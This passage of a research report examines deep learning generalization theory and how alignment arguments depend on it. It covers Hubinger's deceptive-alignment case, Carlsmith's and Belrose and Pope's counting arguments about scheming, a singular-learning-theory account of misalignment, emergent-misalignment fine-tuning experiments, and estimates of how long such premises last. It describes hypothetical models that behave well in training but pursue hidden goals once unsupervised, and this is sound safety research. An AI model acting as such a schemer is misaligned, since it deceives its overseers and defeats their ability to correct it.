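Other results are exact only in a limit: infinite width for the tangent kernel, unlimited data for the free energy formula of singular learning theory, and endless training for the maximum-margin theorem. Results derived in a limit can still be useful. For example, μP, the rule for setting learning rates across network sizes, came from an infinite-width analysis. The tangent kernel's limit removes feature learning, but the kernel is still useful where features barely change, whereas a bound that rises with more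 data has no comparable use.

### What lasted

The theorems lasted, provided people apply them within their assumptions. So did the reproducible phenomena, such as the memorization of random labels, double descent and training at the edge of stability. The disputes also produced tests for any new theory of generalization:

- A measure must distinguish a network trained on true labels from one trained on random labels.
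- The error it predicts must fall as the training set grows, at least where the real error does.
- It should not change greatly when the weights change but the predictions stay the same.
- A guarantee must allow for networks that do well on new data but fail on a mirror image of their training set.

These tests are informative because they could have turned out differently. A reader of *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, a 2026 post by the AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan, asked in the comments what Zhang and colleagues would have found if VC theory had been right. Chan answered that networks would have failed to fit random labels, or would have needed perhaps 100 times as many steps. The networks did fit random labels, and needed only 1.5 to 3.5 times as many steps as with the true labels.

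Most of the theories also share an idea that has survived, which is that training finds a simple solution and simple solutions generalize. The definition of "simple" keeps changing. Simon and colleagues note that researchers have made this idea precise only in very specific settings, and they list as an open question whether deep networks minimize any precise measure of complexity. An argument that needs only some bias toward simplicity therefore has much better support than one that depends on a particular measure of simplicity.

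### From guarantees to training dynamics

The question also changed. According to Simon and colleagues, early theorists asked what functions a model can represent, and later ones asked when learning from a limited sample generalizes. More recently, researchers have asked how weights, features and losses change during training, and they value accurate predictions of average behavior over worst-case guarantees.

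This shift makes theories easier to test, because experimenters can compare them with real training runs. It also lets researchers claim success more easily without explaining why deep networks generalize. For example, the equations for training at the edge of stability closely predict the path of the weights, but not whether the resulting network will do well on new data. Researchers have therefore partly replaced the old theories of generalization with better theories of training.

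### Wilson: the old theory was enough

Wilson blames much of the apparent upheaval on researchers overlooking what others already knew. He quotes David MacKay, who wrote in 1995 that Bayesians commonly fitted models with more parameters than data points. Wilson also uses a Gaussian process, a much older method, to reproduce the experiment with partly random CIFAR-10 labels. The Gaussian process fits every wrong label and still predicts reasonably well, with accuracy falling steadily as more labels are wrong.

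Wilson thinks textbooks helped spread the misunderstanding. A standard textbook from 2006 shows a Bayesian analysis choosing a polynomial of medium degree over one of higher degree. Wilson attributes this to a prior that treats all coefficients alike. With a prior that favors low powers, the same analysis could have chosen a polynomial of any degree. He also points out that when Zhang and colleagues revisited their results in 2021, they gave PAC-Bayes a single sentence.

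The dates in the table support him, but he does not claim that deep learning is fully understood. He lists several things that set it apart, including representation learning, in-context learning and mode connectivity, which means that paths of low loss often join separately trained networks. Like singular learning theory, the old theory shows that a very large model can generalize, but doesn't explain why training a neural network so often produces one that does.

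### Simon and colleagues: a mechanics of learning

Simon and colleagues, a group of 14 researchers, argued in April 2026 that a scientific theory of deep learning is emerging. They call it learning mechanics, by analogy with the branches of physics that describe motion, and offer five lines of evidence:

1. Some simplified networks have exact solutions. Deep linear networks, for example, learn the strongest relationships between inputs and outputs first and weaker ones later.
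2. Limits such as infinite width reveal basic behavior, including the difference between lazy and rich training.
3. Simple empirical laws describe large-scale quantities. Test loss falls as a power of the amount of computing, the amount of data and the size of the network.
4. Researchers can separate the effects of training settings. Doubling both the learning rate and the batch size while halving the number of steps, for example, often leaves the course of training nearly unchanged.
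5. Different systems behave alike. Image generators with different architectures can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise, and the internal representations of language and vision models grow more similar as the models improve.

Nobody can reliably predict the exponents of the power laws for realistic networks, so these laws still lack an accepted explanation. Simon and colleagues cite recent work showing that the apparent convergence of representations depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity. The same kind of problem undermined sharpness and the information bottleneck.

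They also respond to the objection that competent people have searched for a theory for decades without finding one. They argue that deep learning's practical success is recent and has given theorists new phenomena to explain and quick ways to check their answers. The field has grown and now draws on physics, mathematics and neuroscience. Major sciences have also usually taken several decades to develop.

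The point about experiments is the strongest, because theorists working on curvature and μP used them to correct and confirm predictions. The point about time is weaker, since supporters of an unsuccessful program could make it too. Simon and colleagues do not expect a complete theory of language models soon. In the nearer term, they hope for "local theories" of particular parts of deep learning, and they acknowledge that theory still plays little role in everyday practice.

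### Chan: two damaging papers and a partial retraction

In a series of posts in April 2026, Chan argued that two papers had destroyed classical deep learning theory. In his view, Zhang and colleagues ended the hope of explaining generalization through the capacity of a model class, and Nagarajan and Kolter ended the hope of explaining it through the bounds that followed. He defined deep learning theory narrowly, as extending statistical learning theory to networks trained with SGD in order to derive bounds that explain how they behave in practice.

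Chan was also skeptical of learning mechanics, the proposed successor. *Quick Paper Review*, his response to Simon and colleagues, calls their paper more of a manifesto than a neutral assessment. He wrote that learning mechanics had mainly produced more learning mechanics, which explains known phenomena after the fact. He considered μP the notable exception, but thought engineers could also have found it by experiment or with a simple model. He also objected to the program's lower ambition, since it does not try to work out which algorithms a particular network has learned.

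A commenter suggested instead that if sophisticated theories of learning explain so little about the best language models, the missing explanation may lie in the structure of the data. Chan replied that theory was already sophisticated in 2016, and that the random-label experiment had shown that generalization depends on what the network has to learn. He saw no reason to expect a theory of data to be more useful. Simon and colleagues think both kinds of theory are necessary.

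A few days later, Chan partly changed his mind in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory*. He had seen Greg Yang's Tensor Programs, the source of μP, as the work of one brilliant person. He then learned how much it owed to earlier research at Google Brain on how signals travel through random networks, which had already proved special cases of Yang's main theorem. Chan had missed this research because it shared the name "mean-field theory" with another line of work. He now credited the field with at least one tradition that had made cumulative progress and whose predictions had held up in practice.

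He still thought researchers were far from a theory that explains why SGD on overparameterized networks generalizes, why particular architectures work or which features a network learns. He also considered the two papers "genuinely damning" for older PAC-Bayes and uniform convergence approaches. That judgment is too strong for PAC-Bayes as a whole, because its bounds had distinguished true from random labels since 2017.

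### Churn or accumulation

Chan and Dmitry Vaintrob disagreed about the value of partial results. Vaintrob compared current theory to physics before the Second World War, which had useful heuristics, a few solvable cases such as the hydrogen atom, and several limiting cases that each described part of reality. None of these explained the sun, but they were steps toward theories that did. He accused Chan of reducing different kinds of progress to a single verdict on whether theory is good or bad.

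Chan answered that by the 1930s physicists already knew what the sun was made of and roughly where its energy came from. He saw no comparable knowledge of how SGD produces capable systems. He thought a better comparison for the Zhang result was Lord Kelvin's nineteenth-century calculation that the sun was about 20 million years old. Kelvin did not know about radioactivity or the equivalence of mass and energy, and more work with the physics he had would not have corrected the figure. Chan still wanted more investment in theory, but he thought people proposing a new approach should be able to name a new insight comparable to the ones Kelvin lacked.

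The record fits both comparisons. Research on training has built on earlier results, extending work on random networks to μP and work on stability limits to equations for whole training runs. Claims about why networks generalize have changed more often, and the central question is still open.

The table probably makes the record look worse than it is, because famous failures are easier to list than gradual progress, which rarely has a single date or paper attached to it. Even Chan, who knew the field well, overlooked an entire productive tradition. The table also omits failed ideas that few people adopted, because it includes an explanation only if it became prominent enough for someone to challenge it. This may be why none of the nine explanations counts as simply abandoned.

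The choice of rows also matters. Nagarajan and Kolter's paper is the main challenge in two of them, so the cases are not fully independent. A separate row for description-length guarantees would show an idea from the 1990s that researchers are still improving, and a row for feature-learning limits would show a success.

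## Alignment arguments that depend on generalization theory

Predicting how an AI system will behave in a new situation requires a view about the inductive bias of its training. Alignment researchers have based arguments on views taken from double descent, counts of possible models, singular learning theory, and work on norms and stability. Several of these premises are weaker now than when the arguments appeared. Most of the arguments can be made without them, but usually with a less specific conclusion.

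### Larger models and simple policies

A Bayesian learner's prior matters less as data accumulate, and some people inferred that inductive bias would stop mattering for large models trained on large datasets. Hubinger (2019), in *Inductive biases stick around*, used double descent to argue the opposite:

1. Past the interpolation threshold, small and large models both fit the training data exactly. If the larger one does better on new data, the reason must be inductive bias.
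2. If SGD's inductive bias is roughly a preference for simplicity, the larger model is the simpler one.
3. A mesa-optimizer, a learned model that itself searches for outputs that score well on some internal objective, is a simple, compressed policy. The pressure toward such policies therefore persists as models grow.

The first step applies less widely in practice than it seems to. A reader of the post objected that the effect disappears with early stopping, which is consistent with most of the experiments by Nakkiran and colleagues. Language models also never fit their training text exactly, so the step doesn't apply to them.

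Another reader objected to the word "simple," which can mean either smooth or short to describe. Weight decay makes a function smoother without shortening its description, and rounding the weights does the reverse. The case for mesa-optimizers depends on SGD favoring functions with short descriptions, but much of the evidence about SGD concerns smoothness.

The second step no longer depends on double descent. The compression bounds for language models provide more direct evidence, since larger models are more compressible than smaller ones. But a compressible network does not necessarily contain a search. A third reader pointed out that a feedforward network uses each weight once per pass, so each round of a search loop needs its own weights and the loop saves no space. That objection is weaker for a language model that writes out its reasoning, because the model reuses the same weights for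 every new token.

### Models that only seem aligned

Deceptive alignment, also called scheming, is the hypothesized case in which a model behaves well in training because doing so serves its other aims. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger (2022) argues that such a model and a sincerely aligned one act identically in training, so only inductive bias can determine which one training produces. He acknowledges that researchers do not understand these biases well, and considers two possibilities.

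Under high path dependence, similar training runs can produce very different models. His evidence included the hundred copies of BERT whose outputs matched on familiar data but differed on new sentence types. Under low path dependence, all runs converge on the same simple solution. As evidence for this, he cited grokking, in which a network learns an exact algorithm for arithmetic only after long training, and the work of Mingard and colleagues comparing SGD with random sampling. He thought low path dependence slightly more likely.

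The argument for high path dependence supposes that a model first learns rough stand-ins for the intended goal, such as collecting gold coins. It then comes to understand what its trainers want better than those stand-ins reflect. Gradient descent can improve performance by closing this gap in several ways:

- It can refine the stand-ins until they match the intended goal, which takes many steps with diminishing returns.
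- It can replace them with a pointer to the model's own understanding of what people want. Every slightly wrong pointer costs performance, so this path is also long.
- It can extend the stand-ins into long-term goals. A model that understands its training then has a reason to perform well now and collect its coins later.

Hubinger considers the last change short and immediately effective. After it, performance no longer depends on the model's goals, so training stops correcting them. The argument assumes that SGD follows the shortest and steepest of these paths. None of the theories in this report provides a way to measure the length of such a path in a real network, so the ranking is based on intuition about how networks store goals.

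For low path dependence, Hubinger compares how many models of each kind exist and concludes that deceptive ones are more numerous. One of his reasons for taking low path dependence seriously has since weakened, because experiments by Peleg and Hein suggest that SGD and random sampling are less alike than he supposed.

### Counting schemers

Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) sets out the counting argument in general form. A model that is not a schemer needs fairly specific goals to earn high reward, whereas a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because nearly all such goals give it a reason to earn high reward in training. There are therefore "more" schemers than non-schemers, so other things equal, SGD should select a schemer. Carlsmith puts more weight on a "hazy" version, in which the many ways of ending up with a schemer are only a reason to take the possibility seriously.

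Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, answer with a parody that uses the same reasoning to predict overfitting. A network that generalizes has to compute a fairly specific function, while one that overfits can do anything on new inputs. There are therefore "more" overfitting networks, so SGD should select one, but it doesn't. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 of the 100 million possible problems, which have 19,999 possible answers. Of all the functions that fit the training set, the share that gets even half the other problems right is too small for standard high-precision software to compute.

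They blame the principle of indifference, the rule that one should give every possibility equal probability without a reason to favor any. The result depends on how one divides up the possibilities, which *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates with Bertrand's paradox. The problem is to find the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in that circle, but "random" doesn't specify how to pick the chord. The probability is 1/3 if one picks two random endpoints, 1/2 if one picks a random point along a radius and draws the chord at right angles through it, and 1/4 if one picks a random midpoint inside the circle.

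The parody relies on counting functions, but its critics replied that one should count weight settings instead. In the tiny network from the section on simple functions, counting functions would give OR and XOR equal chances, while counting weight settings strongly favors OR. Counting weight settings predicts generalization, so the parody's objection does not apply to it.

A later reply under the essay argues that counting and simplicity are the same thing. If a specification fixes k bits and leaves the rest free, a share 2^(−k) of all bit strings satisfies it, so more strings satisfy shorter specifications. This doesn't settle whether scheming is likely, because the result depends on the numbers assumed. Suppose one honest goal takes 20 bits to specify, and there are 1,000 scheming goals of 25 bits each. Together the scheming goals outweigh the honest one by 31 to 1. If scheming also needs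 10 bits of extra machinery, the honest goal outweighs them by 33 to 1. The reply holds that a powerful system will already have the machinery for long-term planning and deception, so scheming would not need the extra bits. It also grants that deception takes more computation than honesty, which would make scheming less likely if training favors fast algorithms.

Nobody can measure these lengths in a real network. In the debate that followed the essay, Hubinger said he would gladly count over the actual parameter space, but that researchers don't understand it well enough to do so. Even a perfect count would leave out any effect SGD has beyond random sampling.

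Belrose and Pope reject the argument and also put the chance of spontaneous scheming at perhaps 0.1% or less. Refuting an argument for scheming isn't enough to justify such a low figure, so they need positive evidence, and some of the evidence they offer also comes from generalization theory. They cite a bias toward functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply in response to a subtle cue. That bias is at most a tendency, since small adversarial changes to a picture can make an image classifier mislabel it.

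They also doubt that an AI system has a goal that one could replace without changing its abilities. They think goals are descriptions that people apply to patterns of behaviour. If so, counting possible goals is no better than counting possible functions. Neither this objection nor the reply that some humans plainly do pursue hidden goals depends on any theory of generalization.

The 2026 post takes a middle position, arguing that counting gives some evidence, but that this evidence is weaker the less the counted space reflects how training works. For example, most DNA sequences that would produce an animal as intelligent as a mouse might produce one without legs, yet evolution made legs common. A critic answered that friendly goals take up a tiny share of the possibilities under almost any reasonable way of dividing them up. The author replied that this is itself a counting argument, applied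 to the ways of counting.

If a schemer and an honest model behave identically in training, good behaviour in training cannot rule out scheming. This is the only claim that remains without a premise about inductive bias. It is enough to justify looking for other evidence, but it doesn't establish how probable scheming is, and the arguments about doom depend on that probability.

### The case built on singular learning theory

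Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use singular learning theory to explain how training could produce a misaligned model even when the data specify aligned behaviour perfectly. They apply the theory's trade-off between loss and complexity to two solutions. One is simple and misaligned, with loss ℓ(u) and learning coefficient λ(u). The other is aligned but complex, with a lower loss ℓ(v) and a higher coefficient λ(v). If the neglected terms cancel, the Bayesian posterior prefers the simple solution as long as

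n / log n < (λ(v) − λ(u)) / (ℓ(u) − ℓ(v))

If the aligned solution's coefficient is 1,000 higher and its average loss is 0.001 lower, it becomes the favored solution only after about 17 million examples. If the loss difference is 0.0001, because the two solutions give different outputs less often, the number rises to about 190 million. If their outputs never differ in training, as in deceptive alignment, more data of the same kind never helps the aligned solution.

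Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues expect shortcuts that satisfy most of a specification to be simpler than the intended behaviour, because human values involve many exceptions and edge cases. They add that shrinking a model by pruning or rounding its weights sacrifices accuracy for simplicity, which could make the problem worse.

The mathematics is sound for a Bayesian learner with enough data, but the argument's proponents apply it to SGD. They concede that SGD need not find the most probable weights, and cite experiments in which it behaved similarly to a Bayesian learner. In one, transformers learning a regression task first approached a simple solution (low estimated λ) and later moved to a more complex one (higher λ). The simple solution generalized and the later one memorized, so the experiment supports the order from simple to complex, but not the assumption that the simple solution is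 the bad one.

The argument also has two weaknesses that come from the theory. The neglected terms may be large in big networks, and a shortcut that people would call simple does not necessarily have a low λ.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues mainly recommend that researchers learn to read a network's internal structure and to use the data to give it the structure they want. This recommendation doesn't depend on the inequality. The BERT experiment is enough to support it, because it shows that tests on familiar data cannot establish how a network will behave elsewhere. But the paper's prediction of the direction in which training will err requires the theory.

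They also consider the objection that careful experiment will be enough, since it has been enough for building capable models. They respond by comparing AI to early steam engines, which engineers built by trial and error. As pressures rose, boiler accidents killed people, and safe operation came to depend on thermodynamics. The comparison gives a reason to want a theory, but no reason to expect this one to succeed. They accept that a deep enough understanding may be unattainable. Reinforcement learning adds to the difficulty because the model's actions help determine its training data.

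### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is the finding that training a language model on narrow bad data, such as insecure code, can make it broadly misaligned. *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* examines why a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice alone does not learn only to give bad medical advice. It directly measures the competing narrow and broad solutions that the model could learn.

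The researchers fine-tuned a chat model on 6,000 examples of such advice. They added a penalty on the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models' answers to non-medical questions to force a narrow solution.

| Training data and method | Bad answers to medical questions | Misaligned answers to general questions |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice only | about 60% | about 40% |
| Bad medical advice diluted 1:12 with good advice from other fields | under 5% | 0% |
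| Bad medical advice with the penalty | up to 65% | 0% |

Diluting the bad advice with other data did not produce a narrowly misaligned model. When bad advice made up one sixth of the data, the model still became broadly misaligned, and with a smaller share it learned neither the bad advice nor the broad misalignment well. A narrow solution exists, but ordinary training does not find it.

They then compared narrow and general solutions in three forms: a vector added to the network's internal signals, and small add-on matrices (LoRA adapters) of rank 1 and rank 32. They trained all of them on one layer in the middle of a 48-layer model. For each solution, they scaled the trained parameters up and down and recorded the training loss. The general solution reached a lower loss in every form, typically at a smaller norm.

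To test stability, they added noise according to

x′ = √(1 − ε²)·x + ε·y

where x holds the trained parameters and y is noise at right angles to them. At every noise level, the narrow solution's loss rose more. Finally, they started from a narrow solution, removed the penalty and continued training. The model became broadly misaligned again.

The rescaling objection to flat minima is weak here, at least for the single vector, because both solutions are additions to the same fixed network and the vector has no second layer that could cancel a change in its scale. The small-norm premise is also better supported than usual, because fine-tuning appears to be close to linear and gradient descent favors small norms in linear models.

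But the explanation barely depends on this premise, because the general solution also has the lower training loss, so ordinary loss minimization already favors it. In the deceptive alignment arguments, the candidates fit the training data equally well, so only inductive bias can determine which one training selects.

It is less clear why the general solution fits better. One of the researchers suggested in the comments, only as a possibility, that a narrow model needs an internal check for medical questions, and that rare failures of the check add a lot to its loss. Suppose the general model always gives the expected bad answer a probability of 0.8, for a loss of 0.22. A narrow model gives it 0.9 in 95% of cases and 0.01 in the 5% where the check fails. Its average probability is higher, at 0.86, but so is its average loss, at 0.33. A reader asked why the check would fail, since language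 models easily recognize medical questions.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) later looked for other solutions by fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules. They searched for pairs of runs in which one had both lower training loss and better general behaviour than the other. The largest such advantage shrank as they evaluated more answers, so much of it was probably noise. This is some evidence that fine-tuning has low path dependence. It doesn't show that better solutions are absent, because no schedule rewarded a narrow solution.

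Another of their results fits the norm explanation less well. They trained models on human-written chemistry answers from a public forum, using either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answer to each question. Both sets caused broad misalignment, although the downvoted one caused more. The upvoted answers presumably contained little bad advice to generalize from, so part of the effect may be forgetting, in which new training overwrites the model's earlier safety training.

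The model's state before fine-tuning also mattered. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues could use its internal response to each test question to predict 20% to 50% of the variation in alignment scores across questions after fine-tuning. The norm of the change alone would not predict which questions bring out the worst answers.

If the norm explanation were wrong, the misalignment rates and the return to the general solution would still hold for the models tested, but it would be harder to predict which other narrow datasets will have broad effects. The post does not explain why pretraining gives models such a broad and easily reached concept of misalignment.

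### Learning mechanics as a foundation for interpretability

Simon and colleagues hope that learning mechanics will be to interpretability what physics is to biology. Mechanistic interpretability researchers look for the algorithms inside a trained network, and learning mechanics would explain how training produces them. Simon and colleagues list rigorous foundations for AI safety work among the program's goals. They also argue that regulators will find it hard to govern a technology that nobody can describe clearly, and that a theory could identify the quantities worth describing.

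This argument depends on a theory that does not yet exist in the necessary form. The program's successes concern averages over many weights, such as the loss, the curvature and the best learning rate. Safety questions often concern a single mechanism that is active on few inputs. A theory could predict the average loss precisely and still miss such a mechanism, much as the gas laws predict pressure but not the position of any molecule. Simon and colleagues expect their theory to break down in handcrafted and other special cases, and say that its limits should be stated openly. Safety researchers would need to know whether a rare, harmful mechanism is one of these cases.

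Interpretability research can continue without a settled theory of training. Researchers can find a mechanism in a network, switch it off and observe what changes. But they lack a reason to expect the same mechanism in the next model, or to believe that they have found all the important ones. Learning mechanics might supply that reason for features that training reliably produces.

### Why a complete theory of the gap would not be enough

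Suppose theorists could calculate the generalization gap of any network exactly. The calculation would concern the expected loss on the training distribution D. Now take two models that give the same answers except when some condition C holds. If C has probability q under D, and the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, then

|L(h₁) − L(h₂)| ≤ q

Suppose C occurs once in a billion training examples but in 1% of cases after deployment. The models' expected losses on D then differ by at most 0.0000001 percentage points, but their error rates in use can differ by a full percentage point. If C never occurs in training, the models have the same expected loss on D. C could be evidence that the system is no longer supervised, which is the condition that arguments about scheming rely on.

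The problem can arise without deception, as in a video-game experiment that Hubinger and a commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay both discuss. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay at the right end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent kept running right. On the original levels, "go right" and "get the coin" earn the same reward, and neither has a generalization gap.

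A theory of inductive bias could help here by predicting which rule the agent learns. Hubinger describes a simple experiment in which researchers train a network to separate red shapes of one kind from blue shapes of another, then swap the colors. The network consistently classifies by color. Predicting this requires knowing which rule is easier for a particular network to learn from a particular dataset, which takes much more than a general preference for simplicity.

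### Relying on measured behaviour

In the coin experiment, placing the coin at random in a few percent of training episodes was enough to make the agent seek the coin. This remedy rests on a measurement, not on an explanation of why the agent had preferred to run right, so no later theory can undo it. The commenter found the result moderately hopeful because the agent learned the intended rule, even though countless strange rules would also have fitted the mixed levels.

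Methods of this kind are weakened less when a theory is refuted, but they still assume that the tested situations resemble the ones that matter. Accuracy on old image distributions correlates with accuracy on new ones, which gives that assumption some support for ordinary changes in the data. The assumption fails for a schemer, which by hypothesis behaves well whenever it classifies a situation as a test. This is why Hubinger gives top priority to developing tools for looking inside models.

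The emergent misalignment experiments give a small example of what such tools can add. When the penalty on changes outside medicine was too weak, some fine-tuned models gave no misaligned answers to the general questions and seemed to have learned only the narrow task. When the researchers scaled up the fine-tuned parameters, the broad misalignment appeared. These models had learned the general solution, but training had suppressed it enough that it didn't show in their earlier answers.

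## Estimating how long such an alignment framework will last

When an alignment argument relies on a premise from generalization theory, a new experiment or proof can overturn that premise. The dates in the earlier comparison of nine explanations give a rough estimate of how often this happens. The estimated chance that such a premise lasts five more years ranges from 9% to 77%, depending on what counts as a replacement and the date from which survival is measured. The estimate also assumes that past failures are a guide to future ones, an assumption philosophers of science have debated for over a century.

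### From past failures to present doubt

Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, argued against the view that a theory's success is a sign of its approximate truth. He counted a theory as successful if it had worked well, for example by leading to confirmed predictions and explaining a broad range of facts. He listed about a dozen once-successful theories whose central objects, according to current science, never existed, including the crystalline spheres of ancient astronomy, the caloric theory of heat, and the theory that an ether carries light. He guessed that such theories outnumber successful theories with real objects by six to one.

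Some defenders replied that only mature sciences count. Laudan answered that they usually defined a mature science as one whose new theories preserve the old ones, which makes their claim true by definition. He added that the ether belonged to nineteenth-century physics, which is mature if any science is.

Philosophers use the term "pessimistic induction" for inferring from cases like these that current theories are probably false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* reviews the replies. Peter Lewis argued that the induction ignores base rates. If 20 of 1,000 theories are true, and all the true ones succeed along with 5% of the false ones, then 20 true theories and 49 false ones succeed. Most successful theories are then false, even though a true theory is 20 times as likely to succeed as a false one. Success can therefore still be a test of truth,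 but someone who has just adopted a new theory has little reason to be reassured, because true theories may be rare.

Others objected to Laudan's choice of cases. Moti Mizrahi drew 40 theories at random from a list of 124 and found that 72% were accepted and only 15% abandoned. But a recent theory counts as accepted even if it has had little time to fail. Ludwig Fahrbach pointed out that scientific output doubles every 15 to 20 years, so the famous failures come from the first 5% of all scientific work, and most theories of the last 50 to 80 years still stand. Brad Wray replied that someone in 1950 could have said the same about the theories of the previous 60 years, many of which later fell. Even if Fahrbach is right, his long stable period offers little reassurance about deep learning, where most explanations gained support and met their main challenge within a few years.

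John Worrall gave a different reply in 1989. He accepted that theories change but argued that their mathematical structure survives. Augustin Fresnel's equations for reflected light, for example, reappear in James Clerk Maxwell's electromagnetic theory, although physicists no longer believe in the ether that Fresnel assumed. The deep learning record fits this well, since the theorems survived and the tangent kernel's equations became a special case of a broader theory. But alignment arguments usually also depend on an interpretation of the equations, such as the claim that a low learning coefficient means a simple function, and researchers gave up the interpretations that came with the replaced theories.

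### Theories nobody has thought of

The philosopher Kyle Stanford shifted attention from theories that proved false to theories that nobody had thought of. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, he accepts that current theories have better support than any rival scientists have produced, but he worries about rivals they haven't conceived. When Aristotle's mechanics was dominant, the available evidence also supported Descartes's, which nobody had yet conceived. When Descartes's was dominant, the evidence also supported Newton's, which was still unknown. If scientists have repeatedly failed to think of serious alternatives, they are probably failing now. Chakravartty (2007), in *What you don’t know can’t hurt you*, describes this argument as combining two older ones, the pessimistic induction and the claim that evidence does not single out one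 theory.

Deep learning supports Stanford's pattern only in part. Most of the nine explanations were weakened by an experiment or a counterexample rather than replaced by a better explanation, and many of the ideas were decades old. A more direct reason to expect an unknown theory is that none of the nine explains why ordinary networks generalize, so the answer is either some combination of known ideas or something new.

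Bayesians represent the second possibility with a catch-all hypothesis, which is true if every named hypothesis is false. In *New theory about old evidence*, Wenmackers and Romeijn (2015) use an example to show why the catch-all needs a probability above zero. A food inspector assumes that each dish has a 1% chance of infection in a careful kitchen and a 20% chance in a careless one. All five dishes she tests are positive. If she began with equal confidence in both hypotheses, she should now be more than 99.9999% sure that the kitchen is careless. Then it occurs to her that the test strips may be contaminated, which would make every result positive.

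If she had divided all the probability between her two original hypotheses, the new one would start at zero. Bayes' rule could never raise it, because the rule multiplies the starting probability by a factor that depends on the evidence. Suppose instead that she had kept 1% for possibilities she hadn't thought of, and now gives half of that to contaminated strips. Contamination then has a probability of about 97% among the three named hypotheses.

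It is harder to say how much probability to reserve for theories nobody has proposed yet. Abner Shimony thought this catch-all should have no definite probability, and Wenmackers and Romeijn agree, because a hypothesis with no content makes no predictions to judge it by. They recommend keeping only the ratios between named hypotheses when a new one appears. For example, someone who considers one account of simplicity bias twice as likely as another can keep that ratio when a third account appears, but would have to revise a claim that the first is 60% likely. John Earman also worried that if each new theory takes its probability from the same reserve, later theories will start with smaller and smaller probabilities.

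### Turning replacements into a rate

A record of replacements offers a rough way to put a number where Shimony declined to. The simplest model assumes that each theory has the same constant chance of replacement per year, r. If T is the total number of years for which the theories stood, added up over all of them (theory-years), and n is the number of replacements, the calculation takes three steps:

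1. Give each possible rate a starting weight proportional to 1/√r. This is the Jeffreys prior, a standard choice when little is known about a rate.
2. Update on the record, which makes the weight proportional to r^(n − 1/2)·e^(−rT).
3. At rate r, a theory lasts t more years with probability e^(−rt). Average this over the updated weights.

The result is

chance of lasting t more years = (T / (T + t))^(n + 1/2)

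If there were four replacements in 20 theory-years (invented numbers), the framework's chance of lasting five more years would be (20/25)^4.5, or 37%. If only refutations matter and only one of the four was an outright refutation, the chance would be (20/25)^1.5, or 72%.

Even if the model is right, four events are too few to estimate the rate precisely. A 90% range for r runs from 0.08 to 0.42 replacements per year, so the framework's chance of lasting five years could be from 66% down to 12%.

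### The same calculation with real dates

The next table uses the years from the earlier comparison, starting when each explanation became prominent in deep learning. It leaves out VC dimension, which has no clear starting year. The last column counts only refutation as the end of a theory. It therefore shows longer times for theories that researchers restricted or absorbed, since these could still be refuted as of 2026.

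| Explanation | Prominent, then challenged | Years until challenged | Refuted | Years until refuted, or until 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight norms and margins | 2015, 2019 | 4 | Yes, as a predictor | 4 |
| Flat minima | 2016, 2017 | 1 | Yes, as a general rule | 1 |
| Information bottleneck | 2017, 2018 | 1 | Yes, as a general rule | 1 |
| PAC-Bayes and compression | 2017, 2019 | 2 | No | 9 |
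| Simplicity bias | 2017, 2020 | 3 | No | 9 |
| Neural tangent kernel | 2018, 2018 | 0 | No | 8 |
| Double descent | 2019, 2023 | 4 | No | 7 |
| Singular learning theory | 2023, 2023 | 0 | No | 3 |
| Total | | 15 | 3 | 42 |

If every replacement is counted, there were eight in 15 theory-years, which gives an alignment framework an estimated 9% chance of lasting five more years. The estimate rises to 67% if only refutations are counted, since there were three in 42 theory-years.

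The appropriate count depends on which networks the alignment argument is about. If a theory has been restricted to cases that exclude those networks, the argument cannot use it, just as if it had been refuted. For example, a theory that requires fixed features cannot support an argument about pretraining, but it might support one about light fine-tuning. Most alignment arguments concern large language models trained in the ordinary way. Few of the explanations still hold for these models without qualification, so the lower figure is more accurate for most alignment arguments.

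### The premise and the framework

A framework can outlive its premise if its supporters find another route to the conclusion. Let s be the chance that the premise lasts and q the chance that they could restate the argument without it. The framework then lasts with probability

s + (1 − s)·q

With the invented figure of 37% for the premise and an even chance of a restatement (q = 0.5), the chance that some version of the argument survives is 0.37 + 0.63 × 0.5, or about 68%. With the real dates, it is 54% if every replacement counts and 84% if only refutations do. These figures are closer together than the figures for the premise because the chance can't fall below q, but q is a guess. The restated version also usually has a less specific conclusion, as the last section showed.

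An argument that needs two premises is less likely to last than an argument that needs only one of them. If each premise has a 37% chance of lasting and they fail independently, there is a 13% chance that both last. If the same discovery would defeat both, that chance could be as high as 37%.

Doubt about an argument for danger does not make the danger small. Suppose a theory has a 60% probability of being true and implies a 10% chance that training produces a schemer. The other 40% belongs to the catch-all, which implies nothing about schemers. The overall chance of a schemer is then between 6% and 46%. Doubt widens this range whether the theory is reassuring or alarming.

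### How fragile the estimate is

Small changes to the count of all replacements have large effects:

| Change to the count | Replacements | Theory-years | Chance of lasting five more years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 15 | 9% |
| Date the challenge to simplicity bias to 2024, not 2020 | 8 | 19 | 14% |
| Add feature-learning limits, in use since 2018 | 8 | 23 | 19% |
| Treat PAC-Bayes as still standing | 7 | 22 | 22% |
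| Add VC dimension, starting in 1971 | 9 | 60 | 47% |
| Add VC dimension and start every clock when the idea was first stated | 9 | about 180 | 77% |

The last two rows are the least relevant. An idea cannot fail on deep networks while nobody applies it to them, so the decades it went unapplied are not evidence that it is durable. The third row does identify a bias, because the comparison leaves out theories that nobody has successfully challenged, and including them would raise the estimate.

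The cases are also not independent. Norm-based and PAC-Bayes bounds share a main challenge. If we merge them into one case that ran from 2015 to 2019, there are seven replacements in 13 theory-years. The estimate is still 9%, but with even less evidence to support it.

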